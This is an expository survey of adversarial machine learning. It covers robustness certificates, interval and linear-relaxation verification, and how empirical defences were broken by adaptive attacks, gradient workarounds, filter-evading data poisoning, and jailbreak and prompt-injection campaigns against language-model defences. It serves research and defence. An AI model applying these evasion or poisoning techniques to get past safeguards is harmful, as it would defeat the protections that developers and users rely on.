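# Robustness certificates and empirical defences: deterministic, probabilistic, white-box and black-box guarantees

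## What robustness, attack and certificate mean

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model's prediction stays the same under every manipulation from a stated set. An empirical defence also aims to make a model hard to manipulate, but the only evidence that it works is that known attacks fail against it. Both ideas come from adversarial machine learning, the field that studies what happens to a model when someone chooses its inputs or training data to make it fail.

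Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x to one class from a fixed list, such as the numerals 0 to 9 for images of handwritten digits, or "spam" and "not spam" for emails. Nearly all classifiers, including neural networks, compute a score for each class and output the highest-scoring class. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function (its weights) until it classifies most of a set of labelled examples correctly. Developers then report its accuracy, the share of new test inputs that it classifies correctly.

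Accuracy in this sense gives very little information about how a model handles inputs that somebody has altered on purpose. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit two groups with discovering this weakness. Biggio and colleagues showed that a small malicious change to the input could make neural networks and older kinds of classifier err. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. The changes can be tiny. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixels in a photograph of a panda by roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and a leading image network of the time changed its label from panda to gibbon.

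### The perturbation set

Proving anything about small changes requires a definition of "small". The perturbation set, also called the threat model, is the set of manipulations that the analysis allows the attacker to make. B(x) denotes the set of all permitted versions of an input x, including x itself. An adversarial example for x is any x′ in B(x) for which f(x′) differs from f(x).

Researchers usually let B(x) contain everything within some distance ε of x, and three measures of distance dominate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1:

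- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. A budget of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel at once, each by at most ε.
- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The attacker can spend the budget on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.
- The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, with no limit on how far each one moves.

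In two dimensions, the ℓ∞ set is a square around x and the ℓ2 set is a disc. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 (the full range of an 8-bit image), ten pixels by 80 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Budgets in different norms are not directly comparable. On a 28 × 28 image, for example, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 permits an ℓ2 change of up to 2.8.

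All of this is a somewhat arbitrary modelling choice. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the example of a stop sign with stickers, which people still read easily but image networks have misread. The stickers change the pixels beneath them far more than a small ℓ∞ budget allows, so a proof about small ℓ∞ changes does not apply to that attack.

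### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

An attacker can interfere with the training data, the test input, or both. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks partly by whether they happen during or after training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the test input after training, as in the panda example. In a data poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, which changes the model that training produces. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in some training examples and later adds it to a test input to trigger the wrong answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

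For poisoning, the perturbation set contains whole datasets. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) certifies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. The attacker controls the features of a fixed fraction of the nodes and can move each of those feature vectors by at most a distance δ. Other researchers let the attacker flip labels, or insert and delete training examples. Poisoning is harder to analyse than evasion because training on each candidate dataset produces a different model.

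### The certificate as a statement about every member

A certificate against evasion, for the prediction at x, is a proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x).$$

For poisoning, let f_D be the model that results from training on the dataset D, and let B(D) be the set of datasets that the attacker could turn D into. The certificate is then a proof that

$$f_{D'}(x) = f_D(x) \quad \text{for every } D' \in B(D),$$

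and against a backdoor attack it has to cover every pair of a dataset D′ in B(D) and a test input x′ in B(x).

Robustness is hard to prove because the claim covers every input in the allowed set. A single counterexample refutes it, but failed attempts to find one do not prove it unless they exhaust the set, which is far too large for that. For example, if an attacker can move each pixel of a 28 × 28 grey-scale image up or down by one brightness level or leave it alone, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 375 digits. A proof has to cover all of them together. It then holds whatever the attacker knows about the model and however the attacker searches, because every image the search could find is already in the set.

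Most certification methods use a second formulation of robustness to evasion. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes it in terms of the gap between the true class's score and a rival class's score, and the smallest value that gap takes anywhere in B(x). If this minimum is positive for every rival, the true class scores highest throughout B(x) and the prediction is robust. An attack evaluates the gap only at particular points, so the lowest value it finds is at or above the true minimum. A certification method computes a provable lower bound on the minimum, and if that bound is positive for every rival, the prediction is proven robust.

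Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a model misclassifies x, the certificate guarantees only that it makes the same mistake nearby. Li and colleagues include the true label in their definition of robustness, so for them a wrong prediction never counts as robust, but the two definitions agree on correctly classified inputs. Brau and colleagues also note that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a practical way to prove it, and a model that is trivial to certify may have tiny radii.

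### A linear classifier, worked in full

Linear classifiers are the trivial case, and they illustrate all the remaining definitions. A linear classifier with two input features, weights (2, −1) and no bias term has the score 2x₁ − x₂. It outputs class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. At the input (1, 0.5), the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the output is class A.

Suppose the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. Reducing the first feature by ε lowers the score by 2ε, and raising the second by ε lowers it by another ε. The two features contribute separately and each has moved as far as the budget allows, so the lowest score in the square is 1.5 − 3ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.5. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can reach the point (0.5, 1), where the score is zero, and with any larger budget the attacker can flip the prediction. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the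 worst ℓ∞ change to the input of a linear model moves each feature by ε in a direction set by the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which a certificate proves that the prediction is unchanged. Here it is 0.5, but it depends on the norm. For ℓ2, it is the distance to the boundary, which Cohen and colleagues explain is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 1.5/√5, or about 0.67. For ℓ0, it is zero, because changing one feature can change the prediction. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0.2, for example, makes the score −0.1.

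Now let the ℓ∞ budget be 0.55. A successful attack exists, since the corner (0.45, 1.05) of the permitted square has a score of −0.15. The successful attacks fill only a triangle at that corner, with legs of 0.075 and 0.15. Its area is about 0.0056, or about 0.46% of the square's area of 1.21. Someone who tests the classifier with 100 random points from the square has a probability of (1 − 0.0046)¹⁰⁰, about 63%, of finding no successful attack.

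Random testing becomes much less effective as the number of features grows. With 784 weights of equal size m, the worst ℓ∞ change shifts the score by 784εm, whereas uniform random noise from the same box typically shifts it by about 16εm, and half the time in the harmless direction. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has an expected effect of zero on any such score. They also trained a linear classifier (a logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images altered by the worst ℓ∞ change of size 0.25.

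### Sound, exact and incomplete

A certification procedure is sound if it never certifies a prediction that is not robust. For the two-feature classifier, a procedure that applies the larger weight, 2, to both features bounds the loss of score by 4ε and certifies up to a radius of 1.5/4 = 0.375. This procedure is sound because the true loss of 3ε never exceeds 4ε. It is also incomplete, because it fails to certify the prediction at ε = 0.45 even though no attack of that size exists. A procedure that ignores the second feature would bound the loss by 2ε and certify up to a radius of 0.75. It is unsound because the point (0.45, 1.05) lies within that radius but is classified differently.

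An exact procedure, which much of the literature calls complete, decides every case correctly, so if it fails to certify a prediction, an attack exists. The 3ε calculation is exact. If an incomplete procedure fails to certify a prediction, either the prediction is fragile or the bound is too loose to show that it is robust, and the failure alone does not show which. Tightness is how close a bound comes to the true worst case. The lazy procedure, for example, recovers three quarters of the true radius.

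In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) call a radius R around an input x sound if no input within distance R of x changes the prediction, and complete if every larger radius includes some input that does. They note that soundness proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round, so a computed radius can be slightly too large to be sound. Some procedures guarantee soundness only up to a small, stated probability of error.

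Many procedures take an ε and return "robust" or "unknown" rather than a radius. Brau and colleagues point out that a complete procedure of this kind yields a radius by bisection, which narrows the range of ε at each step. But Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake observe in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) that a complete method with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some inputs undecided.

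### Three accuracies and their order

Everything so far concerns one prediction at a time. To judge a whole model, researchers fix a perturbation set and count over a test set. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that no member of the perturbation set can turn into an error. Certified accuracy is the share that the model classifies correctly and for which a procedure has produced a certificate. Accuracy under attack is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack has done its best. For the same model, test set and perturbation set,

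$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any particular attack}.$$

The first inequality holds because soundness means that every certified input is robust. If soundness holds only with high probability, so does the inequality. The second inequality holds because an attack can succeed only on inputs that are not robust, and it may miss some of those. Li and colleagues describe this as attacks over-estimating robustness and verification under-estimating it.

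Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right. A sound procedure certifies 450 of these, and an attack breaks 300. Certified accuracy is then 45%, accuracy under that attack is 60%, and the true robust accuracy lies between the two. The gap comes from the remaining 150 images, which were neither broken nor certified. A stronger attack may lower the 60%, and a tighter procedure may raise the 45%, without any change to the model. Reported accuracies under attack have often fallen after publication, when stronger attacks were tried on the same models.

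An exact procedure closes the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Tjeng and colleagues used one on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a certificate for all the others, so the true robust accuracy on that test set was 95.62%. For larger networks, exact answers are mostly infeasible to compute, which leaves only the lower bound from certificates and the upper bound from attacks.

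Papers use different names for these quantities, and sometimes the same name for different quantities. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for accuracy under a fixed set of attacks, which is the upper bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the same phrase for the share of inputs that a verifier has certified, which is the lower bound.

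## Why surviving known attacks does not establish robustness

Accuracy under known attacks is only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed where those failed. Attackers can study a published defence before choosing a method, whereas its designers can test it only against attacks they know or can think up. Many defences that looked strong when they appeared have since been broken by attacks designed specifically for them. A sound certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Chen and Liu (2022), in *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, motivate certificates on the grounds that performance against known attacks may be a poor guide to performance against unseen ones.

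Attacks only bound robustness from above, and attackers have the advantage of moving second, but neither fact determines how much evidence a failed attack provides. That depends largely on how published defences fared when researchers later attacked them harder. If they nearly always held up, surviving a few good attacks would be a fairly reliable sign of robustness.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

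Most attacks on image classifiers search by gradient. The attacker picks a loss L, a number that is high when the network does badly on the true label y, and computes its gradient, which gives the rate at which L changes as each pixel changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular attack of this kind, repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right).$$

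For an ℓ∞ budget, each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside B(x), the projection Π then moves it to the nearest point in B(x).

PGD fails when the gradient is useless, which can happen even where adversarial examples are plentiful. Take the linear classifier from the previous section, with score 2x₁ − x₂ and input (1, 0.5), and suppose a developer adds a step that rounds both features to the nearest tenth. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, the attacker can still reach (0.4, 1.1), where the score is −0.3 with or without rounding. But rounding removes any tiny change to either feature, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. To get around this, the attacker keeps the rounding when computing the score and ignores it when computing the gradient. The gradient is then (2, −1), and stepping against it leads to (0.4, 1.1).

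Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced this workaround as Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They say a defence has obfuscated gradients when its design deprives attackers of a useful gradient, and they describe three ways this happens. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a non-differentiable step such as rounding. Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomise the network or the input, so a gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run many rounds of computation on an input before classifying it. An attacker can respond to randomisation by averaging the gradient over many draws, and to long computations by searching over a different set of variables, chosen so that the gradient stays usable.

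To find out how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues examined nine non-certified defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the ones presented as robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, although one was a detection method that its designers had not proposed as a defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the threat model stated in each paper, the new attacks broke six of the seven completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. They broke the seventh, which replaces an image of a digit with a similar one produced by a generative network, only partly, and its accuracy under attack was 55%.

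One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. Another defence, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Its designers combined it with adversarial training (explained below) and measured 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone.

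Thermometer encoding had shown a warning sign from the start. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full access to the model reduced it only to 80%. An attacker with more information should not do worse, so the attack with full access was probably malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs of obfuscated gradients. The others are a single-step attack beating a many-step one, an unlimited budget failing to produce 100% success, random sampling finding adversarial examples that gradient search misses, and a larger budget failing to increase success. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report that treating the five signs as a sufficient test then became a trend, and argue that they are not sufficient because they do not fit every case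 of obfuscation. A defence that shows none of the signs may therefore still not be robust, just as one that survives an attack may not be.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is completely specified, using everything known about it and limited only by the threat model. Designers can try such attacks on their own defences before publication, and they increasingly did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Newer defences were still broken, which suggests that poor testing was not the whole problem.

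Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, circumvented all of them, and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended model. Almost all thirteen papers had already reported adaptive attacks. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. The new attacks used existing techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. A common mistake in the original papers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

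Many of the original evaluations had another fault, unrelated to gradients. The attacker's loss is a proxy for a successful attack, and Tramèr and colleagues found that it was often a poor one. Even a perfect search for the highest loss could then have ended at an input that the model still classified correctly. An attack can therefore fail because it searches badly or because it maximises the wrong loss, and the reported accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

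Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they selected, but they chose papers that each illustrated a different idea rather than sampling at random, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail in general. They did report every defence they chose. They do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless, but they do claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. If that is right, the value of an evaluation depends on the skill and persistence of whoever ran it, and readers of a paper have little way to judge either.

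### Poisoned data and language models

The same thing has happened outside image classification. A common defence against data poisoning is to remove anomalous-looking points from the training set. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters, including one that discards points far from their class average and one that discards points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poisoned points amounting to 3% of the clean data. None of the existing attacks the researchers tried got past the filters.

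Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks to get past the filters. To evade the nearest-neighbour filter, they placed the poisoned points in tight clusters, so that each had close neighbours and looked normal. They also proved that, for the main linear classifiers they studied and under mild conditions, poisoned points at two locations can have any effect that a more scattered set could have, so clustering does not weaken the attack. Clustering is less effective against filters based on class averages, because 3% of the data barely moves an average. For these filters, they treated the threshold as a constraint and searched for the most damaging points that would pass. With the filters in place, the attacks raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a linear classifier of film reviews from 12% to 29%. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training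 data, the test set and the training procedure, which is more than many real attackers know. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), a paper on a rival defence, attributes the filters' weakness to the assumption that poisoned points lie far from clean ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent re-evaluation of defences for language models. It covers twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to obtain content that the developer has ruled out, and prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model processes. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used general search methods adapted to each defence, along with a contest with more than 500 human participants, and reached success rates above 90% against most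 of the defences. Each defence had its own benchmark, so these rates cannot be used to rank the defences.

Nasr and colleagues blame the original testing, much of which reused fixed collections of old attack prompts or ran generic attack programs with little computation. They consider this worse than the practice for image classifiers a decade earlier. The problem is also harder to fix for language models, because skilled people still routinely outperform automated attacks, whereas automated attacks that need little computation outperform any human against image classifiers. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore even weaker evidence of robustness.

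### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main counterexample to this record. The idea is to attack the network throughout training and teach it the right answer on the attacked inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right],$$

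where θ stands for the network's weights and the expectation is an average over labelled examples. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted version of x with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that keep even this worst loss low. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD on each from a random starting point in B(x), and then updates the weights as in ordinary training, using the altered images with their original labels.

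On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. On MNIST, with a much larger budget of 0.3, the figures were 98.8% and 89.3%. They released their code and publicly invited others to attack the networks.

If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough worst-case loss at x would certify that nothing in B(x) changes the answer. PGD only climbs to a local maximum, so training lowers the loss at the points that PGD happens to reach. Mądry and colleagues give experimental reasons to think that this is good enough. For several images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, and the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients, but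 they accept that isolated points with much higher loss may exist. In their experiments, a single-step inner attack with a large budget was not good enough, because networks trained against it learned to handle that attack but had no robustness to PGD.

Later attacks have only slightly reduced the robustness originally reported for adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues examined it as one of nine papers, found no sign of obfuscated gradients and could not invalidate its claims. In 2020, a stronger set of attacks lowered its accuracy under attack from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10, and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. Many other defences in the same comparison lost 20 percentage points or more.

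### Standard attack suites

That comparison comes from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which presents AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings, designed so that the result does not depend on the tester's skill. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

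The two versions of PGD use different losses. The first uses cross-entropy, the usual choice, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The second uses a loss built from ratios of score differences, which stay the same when the scores are rescaled.

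The results for three CIFAR-10 models show why an attack suite needs variety. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model still classified correctly under attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255. The second model uses k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the output jump erratically. It was one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. The third model uses a defence by Atzmon and colleagues.

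| Model | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |

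FAB had no effect on k-winners-take-all, while the gradient-free attack removed most of its accuracy. PGD with cross-entropy barely reduced the third model's accuracy, while the other attacks roughly halved it. On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks gave accuracies within half a point of each other.

AutoAttack was tested on 49 deterministic models and found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. For that model, its result was within 0.03 points of that of an attack that needed much more computation. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 of them. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

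RobustBench, a public leaderboard, made AutoAttack the standard. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report that it has more than 120 evaluations, which they ran independently of the models' designers. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it is still the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. The organisers exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop on each input, because AutoAttack may overstate their robustness and no standard replacement exists. These three kinds of model correspond closely to the three sources of obfuscated gradients.

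The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved against each model, and AutoAttack flags its own results when they look doubtful. For the top three CIFAR-10 entries in 2021, the best known attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points more than AutoAttack did. Others have since tried to improve the suite, for example by searching automatically for better combinations of attacks (*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, 2022).

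### What long survival supports

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack means that the attack failed on 4,404 of them. Several groups with full access to the network and a strong incentive to break it had by then lowered its measured accuracy by only a few points. If gradient search or random search could easily find adversarial examples for a large share of those 4,404 images, someone would probably have found them. The network may have survived because adversarial training corrects its answers on the adversarial examples the training finds, whereas the defences that were broken mostly just made such examples harder to find. An attacker using methods of the known kinds will probably do about as well as AutoAttack did.

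This is still an inference from past attacks to future ones, and the attacks were not independent trials. Most of them follow gradients from a point near the original image, so if one misses an isolated adversarial example, the others are likely to miss it too. Croce and colleagues also worry that researchers have tested new attacks on the same few public models so often that some attacks may be overfitted to them. The track record also applies only to the networks that were tested. Someone who trains a new network by the same method has good reason for optimism, but still has to test it.

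Croce and colleagues leave certificates off the leaderboard because certified lower bounds often underestimate robustness badly, especially for networks not trained with certification in mind, while the upper bounds from attacks are typically much tighter. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, argue from the history of broken defences that security-critical uses need guarantees, but they concede that empirical defences achieve the best robustness. These are good reasons to use attacks to estimate how robust a network is on average, but failed attacks don't establish whether a particular one of the 4,404 surviving predictions can be changed. A certificate answers that question whenever it succeeds, though only for the stated perturbation set and usually with some loss of accuracy.

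One MNIST classifier in Croce and Hein's comparison had both attack results and a certified bound. It was trained to be certifiable and was also the MNIST model most resistant to their attacks. Its designers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, so the original figure was at least 2.42 points too high. A verified lower bound of 93.32% was already available, so no future attack within the same ℓ∞ budget can reduce the accuracy by more than another 0.64 points.

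## Deterministic certificates and how they are computed

A deterministic certificate has no failure probability. It comes from a calculation on the network's weights that gives the lower bound on the score gap described in the first section. Methods differ mainly in how tight the bound is and how much computation it takes.

Most deterministic certificates target ReLU networks, which alternate linear layers with ReLU functions. A linear layer turns a vector x into Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. Each neuron then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active if its input z is positive and inactive otherwise. Certification is difficult because neurons can switch between active and inactive as the attacker changes the input. With linear layers alone, the network would be a linear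 classifier, whose worst case can be computed in one line of arithmetic.

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to compare the methods:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + 0.1.$$

Let g be the score gap, and suppose the original input is x = 0 and the attacker can change it to any value in [−1, 1]. Suppose a graph of g shows that it equals 0.1 up to x = 0, rises to 0.6 at x = 0.5 and stays there. The minimum is 0.1, which is positive, so the prediction is robust. Nobody can draw such a graph for a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier (a program that computes certificates) has to work from the weights.

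### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) encloses every number inside the network in an interval, one layer at a time. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describe each interval by its centre c and its radius r. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each input starts with its own value as the centre and ε as the radius. A linear layer turns the vectors of centres and radii into

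$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is W with all the minus signs removed. For a ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of the interval and recomputes the centre and radius. On g, the calculation runs as follows:

- The input has centre 0 and radius 1.
- The first layer computes x and x − 0.5. The centres are 0 and −0.5 and both radii are 1, so the intervals are [−1, 1] and [−1.5, 0.5].
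- The ReLUs turn these into [0, 1] and [0, 0.5], with centres 0.5 and 0.25 and radii 0.5 and 0.25.
- The output layer subtracts the second value from the first and adds 0.1. The centre is 0.5 − 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35 and the radius is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

The final interval is [−0.4, 1.1], while the true range of g is [0.1, 0.6]. The bound is sound, but its lower end is negative, so it does not certify robustness.

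g could reach −0.4 only if the first neuron output 0, which requires x ≤ 0, and the second output 0.5, which requires x = 1. Each interval is correct on its own, but IBP does not account for both neurons depending on the same x. This happens even without ReLUs. Removing both from g leaves x − (x − 0.5) + 0.1, which is always 0.6, yet IBP gives it a radius of 2. Mao and colleagues prove the general version for networks made only of linear layers. The exact radius comes from multiplying the weight matrices and then taking absolute values, whereas IBP takes absolute values first, so terms of opposite sign no longer cancel. In untrained networks, this looseness grows with width and depth.

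IBP is attractive because it is fast. It needs two matrix multiplications per layer, one for the centres and one for the radii, while an ordinary evaluation of the network needs one.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps some of the information that IBP loses. It bounds each neuron's output above and below with linear functions of the neuron's input, whereas IBP uses constants. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) are two widely used methods of this kind.

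Suppose earlier calculations have shown that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is always active or always inactive, so its ReLU is linear on that range and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the output satisfies

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph.

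The method bounds the network from below by working backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. This gives a linear expression in the values of the previous layer, and repeating the step for each earlier layer gives a linear function of the input. Finding the minimum of that function over the permitted box is the same easy calculation as for a linear classifier.

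In g, the first ReLU has weight +1, so the method replaces it by αx. The second has weight −1 and an input between −1.5 and 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5(x − 0.5 + 1.5)/2, which simplifies to 0.25(x + 1). Therefore

$$g(x) \;\ge\; \alpha x - 0.25(x + 1) + 0.1 \;=\; (\alpha - 0.25)\,x - 0.15.$$

On [−1, 1], the lowest value of the right-hand side is −0.15 − |α − 0.25|. A slope of 0 gives −0.4, no better than IBP, and a slope of 1 gives −0.9, which is worse. The best slope, 0.25, cancels the x term and gives −0.15. α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent on the bound.

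Even the best slope does not prove that g is positive, and other lines would not help. At x = 0 the second neuron outputs 0, but the midpoint of its upper line is at 0.25. Any convex relaxation that treats the neurons one at a time has to allow this value, which would make g equal to 0 − 0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15. Multi-neuron relaxations avoid the problem by enclosing several neurons jointly, and on g a joint enclosure of both neurons gives exactly 0.1. However, they need more computation, which Li and colleagues estimate grows up to exponentially with the number of neurons, depending on how many constraints the method includes. They estimate that computation grows with the square of the layer width for IBP and with its cube for CROWN and DeepPoly.

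### Exact search

The fictitious value disappears once the state of the second neuron is fixed. That neuron switches at x = 0.5, so a verifier can split the input range there and bound each part separately.

- On [−1, 0.5], the second neuron is inactive and outputs exactly 0. What remains is g(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
- On [0.5, 1], both neurons are active, so g(x) = x − (x − 0.5) + 0.1 = 0.6.

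The smaller of the two results is 0.1, and g takes that value at x = 0, so 0.1 is the true minimum and the proof is complete.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier computes a quick bound for the whole problem. If the bound is not positive, it splits the problem in two, usually by assuming that some neuron is active in one half and inactive in the other, and bounds each half. It discards every part with a positive bound and continues splitting the rest. If it finds an input with a negative gap, it stops and reports an attack. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is linear on what remains and the bound is exact, so the search always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

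The choice of split affects how long the search takes. Splitting g at x = 0, where the first neuron switches, leaves the interval bound for the right half at −0.4, so IBP would need another split. Linear relaxation would finish immediately, because on [0, 1] the upper line for the second neuron is 0.5x and the bound becomes 0.5x + 0.1. For networks with only a few inputs, splitting the input ranges can be more efficient than splitting the neurons. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits input ranges for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

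Another exact approach hands the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Tjeng and colleagues, whose exact results on MNIST appeared earlier, described each ReLU y = max(0, z) with linear inequalities and one variable a that can only be 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. A mixed-integer solver minimises the score gap subject to these inequalities for all the neurons. Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the linear relaxation again. In the example, the fictitious output of 0.25 at x = 0 requires a = 0.5 for the second neuron, so requiring a to be 0 or 1 rules it out.

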